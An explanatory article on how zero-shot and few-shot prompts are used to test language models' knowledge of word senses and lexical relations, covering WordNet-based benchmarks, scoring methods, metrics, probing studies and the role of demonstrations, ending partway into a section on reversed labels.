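# Zero-shot and few-shot prompts as tests of what language models know about word meaning

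## How word knowledge is tested with prompts

Researchers use zero-shot and few-shot prompts to test what a large language model knows about words, for instance whether it distinguishes a river bank from a bank that takes deposits, or classifies a robin as a bird. A large language model is a program that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A zero-shot prompt asks a question without solved examples, while a few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the question. The score often depends on the kind of prompt, the wording of the question and how the researchers read the answer, so it needs some interpretation before it can count as a measure of knowledge.

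### Senses, glosses and WordNet

Many of these tests take their correct answers from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. In *WordNet*, Miller (1995) defines a word as a form (a string of letters or sounds) paired with a sense (one meaning the form can express). About 17% of the words in WordNet at the time had more than one sense. The noun "leaf" has three: part of a plant, a sheet of paper, and the hinged section of a table.

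WordNet represents a sense by a set of synonyms. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of "board", where {board, plank} identifies the piece of lumber and {board, committee} the group of people. Where no synonym is available, a short definition, or gloss, identifies the sense instead. Glosses were meant to help readers who already know English tell one sense from another, not to teach new concepts. This matters because some tests now show a model only glosses.

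WordNet also records how senses and words relate to each other. The relations that matter most for testing are these:

| Relation | Example | What happens when the pair is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Synonymy (same meaning) | pipe, tube | The relation still holds |
| Antonymy (opposite meaning) | wet, dry | The relation still holds |
| Hypernymy (broader category) | "bird" is a hypernym of "robin" | It becomes hyponymy: "robin" is a hyponym of "bird" |
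| Holonymy (whole to part) | "hat" is a holonym of "brim" | It becomes meronymy: "brim" is a meronym of "hat" |
| Entailment between verbs | "snore" entails "sleep" | It usually fails: a sleeper need not snore |

Miller and his co-authors counted x as a hyponym of y if native speakers accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y". Hyponymy is also transitive, so a maple, which is a tree, is also a plant. Part-whole relations in WordNet are more mixed and include the brim of a hat, the gin in a martini and a ship in a fleet. Antonymy holds between particular words rather than between meanings. "Rise" and "fall" are antonyms, and so are "ascend" and "descend", but most people hesitate to call "rise" and "descend" antonyms.

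### The main tests

Word-in-Context (WiC) tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) built the test from example sentences in WordNet, Wiktionary and the verb lexicon VerbNet. An item is labelled "same" if both sentences are examples of one sense, and "different" if they are examples of two senses. One item pairs "Excite the neurons" with "The fireworks which opened the festivities excited anyone present". Hayashi (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Capability to Identify Lexical Semantic Equivalence*, explains that the correct answer is "different" because the first use concerns a physiological activity and the second a mental reaction. The test set has 1,400 items, half of each kind.

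WordNet lists more than 40 senses of the verb "run", many of them nearly alike, so Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs whose senses were close in meaning. People who judged a sample of the removed pairs matched WordNet's answer only 57% of the time, compared with 80% for the pairs that remained.

In a word sense disambiguation (WSD) prompt, the model gets a sentence and a list of glosses for one word in it, and must choose the gloss that fits. Qorib, Moon and Ng (2024), in *Are Decoder-Only Language Models Better than Encoder-Only Language Models*, give an example in which the sentence mentions the "art" of change-ringing, an English way of ringing church bells. The four glosses describe works of art collectively, the creation of beautiful things, a skill that comes with study and practice, and the pictures in a printed publication. The correct answer is 3, the skill.

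A list of glosses shows the model how finely to divide a word's meanings. WiC provides no such list, and in *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) attribute part of its difficulty to this. One of their items pairs a sentence about a woman joining a tennis club with one about a club voting to raise its membership fees. The label is "same", since both clubs are associations. A model that distinguishes a sports club from a decision-making body will answer "different", even if it has interpreted each sentence correctly.

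In relation prediction, the model names the relation between two words or two senses. Bare words can be ambiguous. For example, "night" is the opposite of "day", but it is also part of a day of 24 hours. Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, therefore show the model glosses without the words. An item in this format could pair two glosses from Miller, with "the main organ of photosynthesis in higher plants" (leaf) as sense A and "a functional and structural unit of a plant" (plant organ) as sense B. The model answers with a digit from 1 to 5, standing for hypernym, hyponym, antonym, holonym and meronym, in that order. The correct digit is 1, because B is the broader category. The researchers then swap the glosses and ask again, and the correct digit becomes 2. A pair counts as correct only if both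 answers are right. An older format fixes the relation and asks for the missing word. For example, either "bird" or "animal" would correctly complete "a robin is a type of".

Lexical entailment between verbs works much like entailment between sentences. "Snore" entails "sleep" because anyone who snores is asleep. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2024), in *Talking the Talk Does Not Entail Walking the Walk*, give a model two verbs, sometimes with glosses, and ask which entails the other. For this pair, the permitted answers are that "snore" entails "sleep", that "sleep" entails "snore", or that there is no entailment. The reason for an entailment varies by pair. Limping is a way of walking, whereas succeeding requires having tried first.

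In other tests, the model must classify a phrase as idiomatic or literal. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*, use Turkish sentences in which the same verb appears in both kinds of phrase, so the model cannot classify them by the verb alone. In one sentence, Ali "gave inspiration" to Ayşe, which in Turkish means that he inspired her, and in another he gave her a pen. The model must answer 1 for the idiomatic sentence and 0 for the literal one.

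### The parts of a prompt

Here is the "excite" item as a zero-shot prompt, in plain wording that follows no single study:

```
Decide whether the target word has the same meaning
in both sentences. Answer yes or no.

Target word: excite
Sentence 1: Excite the neurons.
Sentence 2: The fireworks which opened the festivities
excited anyone present.
Answer:
```

The first two sentences are the instruction. "Yes" and "no" are the answer labels, the only strings that count as answers. The target word and its two sentences form the test item. The instruction, the field names and the closing "Answer:" make up the template, which stays the same for every item. To run all of WiC, a researcher inserts each of the 1,400 items into this template.

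A two-example prompt puts two solved items, both from WiC, ahead of the test item:

```
Decide whether the target word has the same meaning
in both sentences. Answer yes or no.

Target word: air
Sentence 1: Air pollution
Sentence 2: Open a window and let in some air
Answer: yes

Target word: justify
Sentence 1: Justify the margins
Sentence 2: The end justifies the means
Answer: no

Target word: excite
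Sentence 1: Excite the neurons.
Sentence 2: The fireworks which opened the festivities
excited anyone present.
Answer:
```

The "air" and "justify" items, with their answers filled in, are the demonstrations. The correct continuation of both prompts is "no".

Studies differ in their demonstrations and answer labels. Qorib and colleagues drew four demonstrations at random and kept the same four for every item, while Cao and colleagues used five, one for each possible answer. Karakaş and Şimşek call a prompt "one-shot" when it has one idiomatic and one literal example for each verb pattern, so the term can mean one example per class. Hayashi asks for T or F, while Qorib and colleagues use yes and no. A prompt setting is one full combination of template, demonstrations and method of reading the answer.

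Demonstrations do not change the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. They only lengthen the text that the model processes before it assigns probabilities to the next token, though this may shift those probabilities a great deal. Karakaş and Şimşek contrast prompting, which involves no gradient updates (the small corrections made to the weights during training), with a separate classifier that they trained on labelled Turkish sentences.

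### Two kinds of model and two ways of reading an answer

A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model, such as a chat assistant, is a base model trained further on requests paired with suitable replies, often with human ratings of the replies. The difference is clearest with a zero-shot prompt. An instruction-tuned model will usually try to answer, while a base model may continue with another quiz question, because quiz questions tend to follow one another in its training text.

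Instruction tuning does not guarantee better results on word meaning. Qorib and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of two open models from 2023, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, on WSD examples. The base version of Mistral then scored 78.0 and the instruction-tuned version 65.2. Llama's scores were closer, at 79.1 and 78.1. Because the models were tested after this extra training, the results do not show which version would do better from a prompt alone.

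Researchers can have a program search the model's generated reply for a valid label. If the program finds none, they usually count the item as wrong, even though the model may have known the answer and failed only to give it in the required form. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, the share of replies in which the small model Marco-Nano produced a digit from 1 to 5 rounds to 0% in the zero-shot setting, but was 100% with five demonstrations. Its zero-shot score of zero is therefore almost no evidence of how well it knows word relations.

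The alternative is to read the answer from probabilities. The researcher ends the prompt at "Answer:", looks up the probability of each label as the next token, and picks the more probable one. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.12 and "no" 0.30, with the remaining 0.58 spread over everything else, the researcher records "no", although the model might well have written something else. Qorib and colleagues used this method, with "yes" and "no" as labels for WiC and the option numbers for WSD. Greco and colleagues achieved a similar result with software that forces the model to generate one of the permitted answers. Both methods give every item a valid label, but they hide whether the model would have produced one unaided.

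Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" still requires a metalinguistic prompt, which asks the model for a judgement about language. Direct probability measurement does not involve such a question. For example, a researcher might compare the probabilities of "bird" and "fish" after "a robin is a type of".

A model that must answer immediately with one token also can't reason before answering. Cao and colleagues switched reasoning off in all 17 models they tested, including two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, to keep the comparison even. The same models might score differently with reasoning on.

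### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Suppose that a model answers 20 WiC items, ten of each kind:

| Correct answer | Model answers "same" | Model answers "different" |
|---|---|---|
| Same (10 items) | 6 | 4 |
| Different (10 items) | 2 | 8 |

Accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The chance level is the average score from guessing, here 50%. In WSD with four glosses to choose from, it is 25%. In relation prediction with five labels, guessing is right 20% of the time in one order and 4% of the time in both orders.

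Precision and recall each concern one answer, which the researcher designates as the positive class. Take "same" as positive. Precision is the share of the model's "same" answers that are correct, 6 of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of the true "same" items that the model finds, 6 of 10, or 60%. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in a single number that is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

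Precision and recall depend on which answer is treated as the positive class. On the WiC test set, Hayashi found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a precision of 79.5% and a recall of 72.6% for "same". For "different", the same answers gave a precision of 74.8% and a recall of 81.3%. Accuracy was 76.9% in either case.

Accuracy can be very misleading when the classes differ in size. Karakaş and Şimşek's Turkish idiom detection test has 147 sentences, 49 idiomatic and 98 not. A program that labelled every sentence non-idiomatic would get 98 right, or 66.7%. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, also got 98 right with a zero-shot prompt, but it found only 3 of the 49 idiomatic sentences and wrongly marked 3 others as idiomatic. Its precision was 50%, its recall 6.1% and its F1 about 0.11.

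With more than two classes, researchers often compute F1 for each class and take the plain average, which gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. Cao and colleagues do this for their 3,069 pairs, of which 2,332 are hypernymy and only 78 antonymy. In the zero-shot setting, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.72 on antonymy, 0.72 on hypernymy and 0.01 on holonymy. The average, 0.48, is far from all three scores.

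## What a right or wrong answer shows about knowledge

When a model fails on a prompt, researchers often conclude that it lacks the knowledge being tested. If it fails without examples but succeeds with them, they often conclude that it already had the knowledge and only needed to see what the task was. "Knowledge" here means information that the model acquired in training and can use, for instance, to tell one sense of "bank" from another.

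### The premises of the two inferences

The inference from failure to missing knowledge has three premises:

| Premise | How it can be false |
|---|---|
| The score reflects the answers that the model gave | The scoring program finds no valid label in a reply and counts it as wrong |
| The reference answers are correct | The dictionary separates two uses that most speakers would call the same, or the reverse |
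| A model with the knowledge would answer this prompt correctly | The model misinterprets the question, or continues the text without answering it |

The inference from success with examples to earlier knowledge has these premises:

| Premise | How it can be false |
|---|---|
| The model does better than chance | A guessing model gets lucky on a small test |
| Only a model with the knowledge could do this well | The items contain surface clues that give away the answer |
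| The examples did not supply the knowledge | The examples state the tested fact, or teach the model a rule that it lacked |

If a model fails without examples but succeeds with them, we can't conclude both that it lacked the knowledge because it failed and that it had the knowledge because it succeeded. At least one of these inferences must rest on a false premise, and the task is to find out which.

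### An early case: GPT-3 on WiC

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and MT-NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2021, were very large base models for their time. Their published accuracies on Word-in-Context (WiC), in percent, are now of historical interest only, but they show how easily both inferences go wrong:

| Model | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.0 | 48.6 | 55.3 |
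| MT-NLG | 48.6 | 51.3 | 58.5 |

A score of 0 on WiC would not show that GPT-3 knew nothing about word senses, because a model can score about 50% by guessing and exactly 50% by giving the same answer every time. To score 0 with valid answers, GPT-3 would have had to get every item wrong. The development set, a smaller set that researchers use while adjusting their methods, has 638 items, and a guessing model would get all of them wrong about once in 10^192 attempts. A model that reliably got every item wrong would have to distinguish the two kinds of item perfectly, since swapping its answers would bring the score to 100%.

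The zero therefore provides almost no evidence about word knowledge. The scoring program may have found no valid labels, or the scoring may have contained a mistake. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, discusses the model's few-shot result on WiC but does not explain the zero. For MT-NLG, the researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which gives every item a valid answer, and the zero-shot score was close to 50%.

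The few-shot score of 55.3% is also less informative than it looks, because it comes from the development set. On the test set, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 examples in the prompt, which is no better than guessing. The researchers had tried several phrasings of the task, and none worked well. Keeping the best of several phrasings tried on the same items can raise a score by luck alone, though the paper does not establish that this happened. MT-NLG's 58.5% corresponds to 373 correct answers out of 638. Guessing would rarely produce that many, so the model probably had some relevant information when it answered. We can't tell from the score whether that information came from its training or from the examples.

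The same GPT-3 did much better on another test of word knowledge, 374 analogy questions from the SAT (an American college entrance exam). One question is "audacious is to boldness as", followed by five word pairs, and the correct answer is "sanctimonious is to hypocrisy". GPT-3 scored 53.7% with no examples, 59.1% with one and 65.2% with several. Guessing would give 20%, and the average college applicant scored 57%. A few examples could not have taught GPT-3 the meanings of hundreds of rare words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* suggests that it failed on WiC because it was weak at tasks that require comparing two sentences, and the SAT scores rule out a general ignorance of word meaning as the cause.

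### Asking a question or reading probabilities

If a model knows something but cannot answer a question about it, another method might reveal that knowledge. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared direct probability measurement with metalinguistic prompts. They tested three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters (the model's weights), and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. None of the prompts included solved examples.

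The experiment closest to word meaning used 395 pairs of sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". For the direct measurement, the researchers gave a model "The archer released the" and checked whether "arrow" was more probable than "interview" as the next word. For the metalinguistic version, they asked the model which of the two words was more likely to come next, using three wordings of the question, and compared the probabilities of the same two words as answers. If a model's answers matched its own predictions perfectly, it would do equally well on both versions. The other experiments concerned the last word of a sentence and the grammaticality of 735 sentence pairs, which the researchers presented first one sentence at a time and then side by side.

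Direct measurement gave the best results in nearly every comparison. One of the few exceptions was that the GPT-3.5 models did relatively well on the archer sentences when given the most elaborate of the three questions. The two methods also agreed less the further a question was from predicting the next word.

The grammar experiment favoured direct measurement in one respect, because that method always compares two sentences, whereas the first set of questions showed the model only one. Models that scored above chance did better when the question showed both sentences, but direct measurement still scored higher. Hu and Levy conclude that failure on a metalinguistic prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

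Hu and Levy compare this gap to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction does not apply to language models. He reasoned that more time can help people correct a slip but does not help a model, so a model's errors directly reflect its competence. Hu and Levy answer that models do correct some errors when the prompt includes examples or when they can reason before answering. This seems a good reply, although an example might also have taught the model something.

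Measuring probabilities directly also has limits. When Hu and Levy repeated the side-by-side grammar test in Chinese with a GPT-3.5 model, direct measurement had an accuracy of only 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the questions. They suggest that a model optimized for English may need some Chinese text before it can assess a Chinese sentence. Researchers also need access to the probabilities, and OpenAI removed access to them for arbitrary tokens from one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

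It is not obvious how to restate many questions about word meaning as comparisons of probabilities. "Arrow" and "interview" can fill the same place in a sentence, so their probabilities can be compared, but it is hard to find two strings whose probabilities would show whether "excite" has the same sense in two sentences. A true continuation may also be improbable for reasons unrelated to knowledge. After "a robin is a type of", "animal" is less probable because "bird" is also a possible continuation, even if the model has learned that robins are both.

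### Why small models may seem to know less

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that asking a question hides more knowledge in small models than in large ones, which makes their scores harder to compare. They took the idea of a task demand, a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested, from research on children. For example, infants of six to nine months will look at an object when someone names it, long before they can say the name, so a test that required speech would miss what they know.

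Hu and Frank tested 13 open base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, from five families. Each of four abilities had a test with higher demands and one with lower demands:

| Ability | Higher demands | Lower demands |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given answers |
| Solving trick questions | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given answers |
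| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about it | Read the word's probability directly |
| Recognizing the grammatical sentence | Answer a question about it | Compare the sentences' probabilities |

The researchers then measured how the gap between the two tests varied with model size. For most of the tasks, they expressed accuracy as log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the proportion correct. If a small model scores 80% on the easier format and 55% on the harder one, and a large model scores 90% and 80%, the gap is 1.39 − 0.20 = 1.19 for the small model and 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81 for the large one, so the harder format lowers the small model's log odds more.

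The gap shrank significantly with model size for digit patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammaticality (p = 0.046), but not for the trick questions. The p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if size made no difference. The grammaticality result is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and two of the model families scored near chance at every size when they had to answer a question about grammar. Training had a similar effect. In ten snapshots of one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, the easier formats revealed its abilities earlier in training.

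A question-based test may therefore exaggerate how much more a large model knows than a small one. This should apply to word meaning too, though Hu and Frank did not test word senses or relations. They used one wording for each question and tested only base models. The demands of such a test may be much lower for a current chat model. Neither this study nor Hu and Levy's tested prompts that let a model reason step by step before it answers, which is how people now use many of the strongest models.

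### When one model gives different answers

Some researchers have applied several methods to the same model and the same words. Hayashi (2024), in *Reassessing Semantic Knowledge Encoded in Large Language Models through the Word-in-Context Task*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe how a word's meaning differed between the two sentences of a WiC item. Hayashi then trained a small classifier, built on the language model BERT, to answer the item from the sentences and the description. The descriptions included no initial "yes" or "no" that the classifier could copy. Accuracy on the test set was as follows:

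| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot answer | 61.9% | 75.3% |
| Classifier with the model's descriptions | 70.3% | 73.3% |

The classifier scored 67.3% with no descriptions at all.

GPT-3.5's descriptions seem to contain knowledge that the model did not use in its own answers. Accuracy rose from 61.9% with GPT-3.5's zero-shot answers to 70.3% with a classifier that used the descriptions, but the descriptions added only about 3 points. The classifier beat the zero-shot answers even without them, and its 5,428 labelled training items could have taught it how WiC separates senses. For GPT-4, answering directly worked better than using the classifier.

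The "excite" item shows how a model can describe a difference and still get the answer wrong. When Hayashi asked for an answer and a reason, GPT-4 answered that "excite" had the same meaning for neurons and for people watching fireworks. When asked instead to contrast the two uses, GPT-4 described the first as physical or biological and the second as emotional. It evidently had the information it needed to tell the uses apart but misjudged, at least by WordNet's standard, whether the difference was large enough to count as a difference in meaning.

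That standard is open to doubt. Hayashi examined 115 test items that the classifiers had all answered incorrectly and suspected that nearly half had the wrong label, though a native speaker had yet to check them. One item has the label "different" for "wash" in washing dishes and washing towels. Another has the label "same" for "neck" in a horse that won by a neck and a woman's long, graceful neck. The suspected errors make up about 4% of the test set, too few to explain a score at chance level, but they could affect a comparison between two good models.

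Models also give contradictory answers about categories. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the answers a model produces with the answers it accepts. To test production, they measured the probability of "mammal" after "A poodle is a kind of". To test acceptance, they asked whether a poodle is a mammal and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, gave "fruit" as the most likely completion of a sentence about what kind of thing olives are, but answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

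The researchers did this for many true and false word pairs and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For hypernymy, Gemma's correlation was 0.76. However, two methods that both separate true pairs from false ones will correlate for that reason alone. The correlation was only 0.55 among the true pairs and 0.45 among the false ones. For a test of whether one word can replace another in a sentence, the correlation was 0.58 overall, 0.33 among acceptable substitutes and 0.37 among unacceptable ones.

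Not all of this disagreement is a failure to use knowledge. Gemma correctly preferred "yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as a continuation, perhaps because "dog" is a more natural way to finish the sentence. More agreement also doesn't always mean better answers. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma to rank its "yes" answers in the same order as its continuations, the hypernymy correlation rose to 0.94, but Gemma's ability to separate true pairs from false ones through yes/no questions fell slightly, from 97.0 to 93.5 on a scale where guessing gives 50.

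A third method avoids the model's answers altogether. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, known as its internal state. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a relation between two words from these numbers. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, used 1,000 pairs from WordNet for each of four relations, as well as 1,000 unrelated pairs. They placed each pair in neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected", which contain no question about the relation. No word appeared in both the training and test sets. The accuracies below are for the best layer of each model, and guessing would score 20%:

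| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Hyponymy | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Hypernymy | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Synonymy | 49% | 54% | 74% |

Even Pythia-70M, with only 70 million parameters, carries some information about these relations. But a probe also learns from its training pairs, so its accuracy doesn't measure only the language model. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which a probe for hypernymy in BERT scored above 90% when one word of each test pair had appeared in its training data, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new. Diera and Scherp's strict split guards against this problem.

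It is harder to show that a model uses the information a probe finds. Diera and Scherp altered selected features of the internal states, which reliably changed the probe's prediction in Llama, but they did not measure the effect on the text Llama generates. A successful probe therefore makes a wrong answer weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model could ever have answered correctly.

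### Whether a fair test includes examples

Participants in psychology experiments usually receive instructions and some practice. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, argues that comparing them with language models is unfair unless the models receive something similar. Lampinen compares testing a model without context to shouting a question at a stranger on the street, who may well know the answer but walk on without giving it.

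Lampinen's case is about grammar. In a sentence such as "The doctors that the bicyclist by the trees visits are old", a model must choose the singular "visits", although the nouns on either side of "bicyclist" are plural. Earlier research found that people handled such sentences better than models. But the people had completed 40 training trials and received feedback on every answer, whereas the models were given no instructions or examples.

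Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural verbs. Without examples, the model did worse than chance in two of the difficult conditions. With two simpler sentences before the test sentence, it made fewer errors than the human participants in every condition. With eight, its error rate was below 10% in every condition. A reanalysis of the human data suggested that people were near chance the first time they saw the hardest sentences after training, although only 55 people took part and each saw that type of sentence five times.

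Chinchilla's initial failure also shows that direct probability measurement can mislead. The model did badly even though there was no question to misinterpret. Its training text includes jokes, hurried forum posts and plenty of bad grammar, so an ungrammatical verb may be a reasonable prediction when nothing indicates that careful writing will follow.

To check whether the examples in the prompt had taught Chinchilla the grammar, Lampinen used different vocabulary in the examples and the test sentences, and tried a prompt in which none of the eight examples had a nested structure. Chinchilla still did much better than the people on the hardest sentences, so it must have learned most of what it needed in training. A similar check for WiC would use examples with none of the tested words. A model might learn from such examples how strictly to judge sameness, but it could not learn the senses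 of a tested word such as "excite".

The case for zero-shot prompts is that they don't need such checks. In another of the GPT-3 tests, the model had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded 8% of the time without examples, 45% with one and 67% with many. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* concludes that the model appears to learn such tasks from the prompt. Similarly, if a demonstration in a test of word relations labels "robin" and "bird" as a hypernymy pair, a model might give the same label to "sparrow" and "bird" merely because "bird" appears again. A zero-shot prompt removes this source of help, spares the researcher from choosing examples, and is closer to how most people question a chatbot.

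Both sides have a point. If a model succeeds without examples, that is good evidence that it already had the knowledge, provided that surface clues cannot explain the success. If it fails, it may simply not have taken up the task. With examples, failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because it has seen what to do, but success may be partly due to the prompt. A model that fails with one set of examples might also succeed with another. Lampinen cites later work by Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald on whether models apply what is true of a category to its members. A few examples improved the answers, but how much they helped depended on the model and on whether a misleading shortcut was available.

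## What the examples in a prompt do

A demonstration can raise a model's score on a test of word meaning just by making it clear that the answer should be "yes" or "no". It can also give away the fact that the test asks about. There are at least five things a demonstration can do, and a researcher can study each of them by changing the prompt:

| What the demonstration does | How it could do this in a WiC prompt | An experiment that isolates it |
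|---|---|---|
| Shows the form of the answer | "Answer: no" shows that the answer is one word | Keep the layout, but fill it with unrelated sentences and random labels |
| Shows which distinction the question is about | Solved pairs show that the question concerns meaning, not spelling or topic | Keep real items and real labels, but assign the labels at random |
| Ties labels to categories | If the labels are "foo" and "bar", solved pairs show which one stands for "same meaning" | Reverse the labels, or use meaningless ones |
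| Shifts how often the model gives each answer | Seven "yes" examples out of eight may make "yes" more likely | Vary the share of each label, but keep every label correct |
| Supplies information about a word | A solved pair for "excite" shows that two of its uses count as different | Compare examples about the tested word with examples about unrelated words |

The two-example prompt for "excite" shown earlier does the first three of these things at once. It uses each label once, so it should not favour either answer much, and it contains no information about "excite". That would change if a researcher added this demonstration:

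```
Target word: excite
Sentence 1: The current excited the nerve.
Sentence 2: The news excited the children.
Answer: no
```

A model could now answer the test item by matching "neurons" with "nerve", even if it had never learned that "excite" has two senses.

Examples can also show how finely to divide a word's meanings. If the tennis-club pair from Zhou and colleagues were used as an example, it would give the model information about WiC's standard but little about the word "club".

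### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the labels in a prompt need to be correct. They gave six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, prompts with 16 labeled examples, and replaced each label with a random one. Across 26 datasets, including sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. The models usually still did much better than with no examples.

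On a two-way task, about half of random labels are correct by chance, so the researchers also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples. Other changes often lowered scores more. Using sentences from an unrelated source in the examples lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models chose a label directly. Examples with only sentences or only labels were about as good as no examples, or worse.

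Min and colleagues conclude that the models learned these abilities in training and that the examples mainly helped them identify the task. If this were also true of WiC, a few-shot score would be good evidence of prior knowledge. But several of these models were hardly better than chance on many of the datasets, where random labels could not have made them much worse.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply to Min and colleagues, reports much larger effects on some datasets. The researchers fitted a line to accuracy (y) against the percentage of correct labels (s):

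y = β₀ + β₁s

The slope β₁ measures how many points accuracy falls for each one-point fall in the percentage of correct labels. Across 17 datasets it was 0.309, so going from all correct to all wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 points. The slope was close to zero for some datasets but reached 0.815 for hate speech detection, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and wrong labels. Where the slope was below 0.1, the models mostly performed poorly even with correct labels.

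The reply also introduces a measure of how much of the gain from examples depends on their labels, the ground-truth label effect ratio:

GLER = (score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − score with no examples)

Suppose a model scores 55% on WiC with no examples, 60% with randomly labeled examples and 70% with correctly labeled ones. Correct examples add 15 points, and 10 of those depend on the labels being correct, a ratio of 0.67. The other 5 must come from something else in the examples, such as the form of the answer. The ratio is unreliable when examples barely help, because the total gain it divides by is close to zero.

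Accuracy can also miss an effect of random labels. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probability that Llama and Falcon models gave to the correct label, with as many examples as would fit in the prompt. When a model beat guessing after seeing correctly labeled examples, switching to random labels almost always lowered this probability, even if accuracy hardly changed. The drop grew with the number of examples. On four tasks that involve comparing two sentences, as WiC does, the smaller models struggled to beat guessing. A random-label experiment on WiC would therefore need a model that scores clearly above 50% with correct labels.

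Models still answer in the required format when the labels in the examples are random. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), shuffling the labels among the examples did not affect how often two audio-processing models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, did so. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) separates gains in format from other gains by sorting replies into three groups. In a WiC test, a reply might be a rambling comment on both sentences, a label that is not allowed, such as "maybe", or a valid "yes" or "no". The model has become better at distinguishing the items only when a valid but wrong answer becomes right.

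### Recognizing a task or learning it

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two reasons why examples might help. In task recognition, the examples identify a task that the model already learned in training. In task learning, the model picks up a new rule that links inputs to labels. If only recognition takes place, it makes no difference which label goes with which example:

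p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Here x is the test item, y is its label, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs and labels of the examples. The researchers compared three kinds of prompt, which would look like this for WiC:

| Prompt | WiC version | What could help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | An instruction, with correct "yes" and "no" labels | Recognition and learning |
| Random | The same instruction, with random "yes" and "no" labels | Recognition |
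| Abstract | No instruction, with "0" for one category and "1" for the other | Learning |

The models were from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On average over 16 datasets, accuracy with random labels was about the same at every size. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by around 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra examples, but large ones improved steadily. With only 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models scored as well with abstract labels as with ordinary ones. The improvement was weaker for judging whether one sentence follows from another than for sentiment, so it might also be weak for WiC.

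A model that succeeds with abstract labels may have learned the underlying distinction from the prompt or, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, matched the labels to a concept it already had. The second explanation seems more likely for WiC, since 16 examples could show that "1" stands for "same meaning" but could hardly teach a model to compare the senses of any word in English.

There is some evidence that task recognition and task learning are separate processes inside a model. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found that they depend on different attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens.

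### Reversed labels

Reversing the labels makes the examples conflict with the labels' ordinary meanings. In WiC, every example pair that uses a word in the same sense would have the answer "no". If researchers keep the usual answers for the test items, a model that follows the examples perfectly will score well below 50%.

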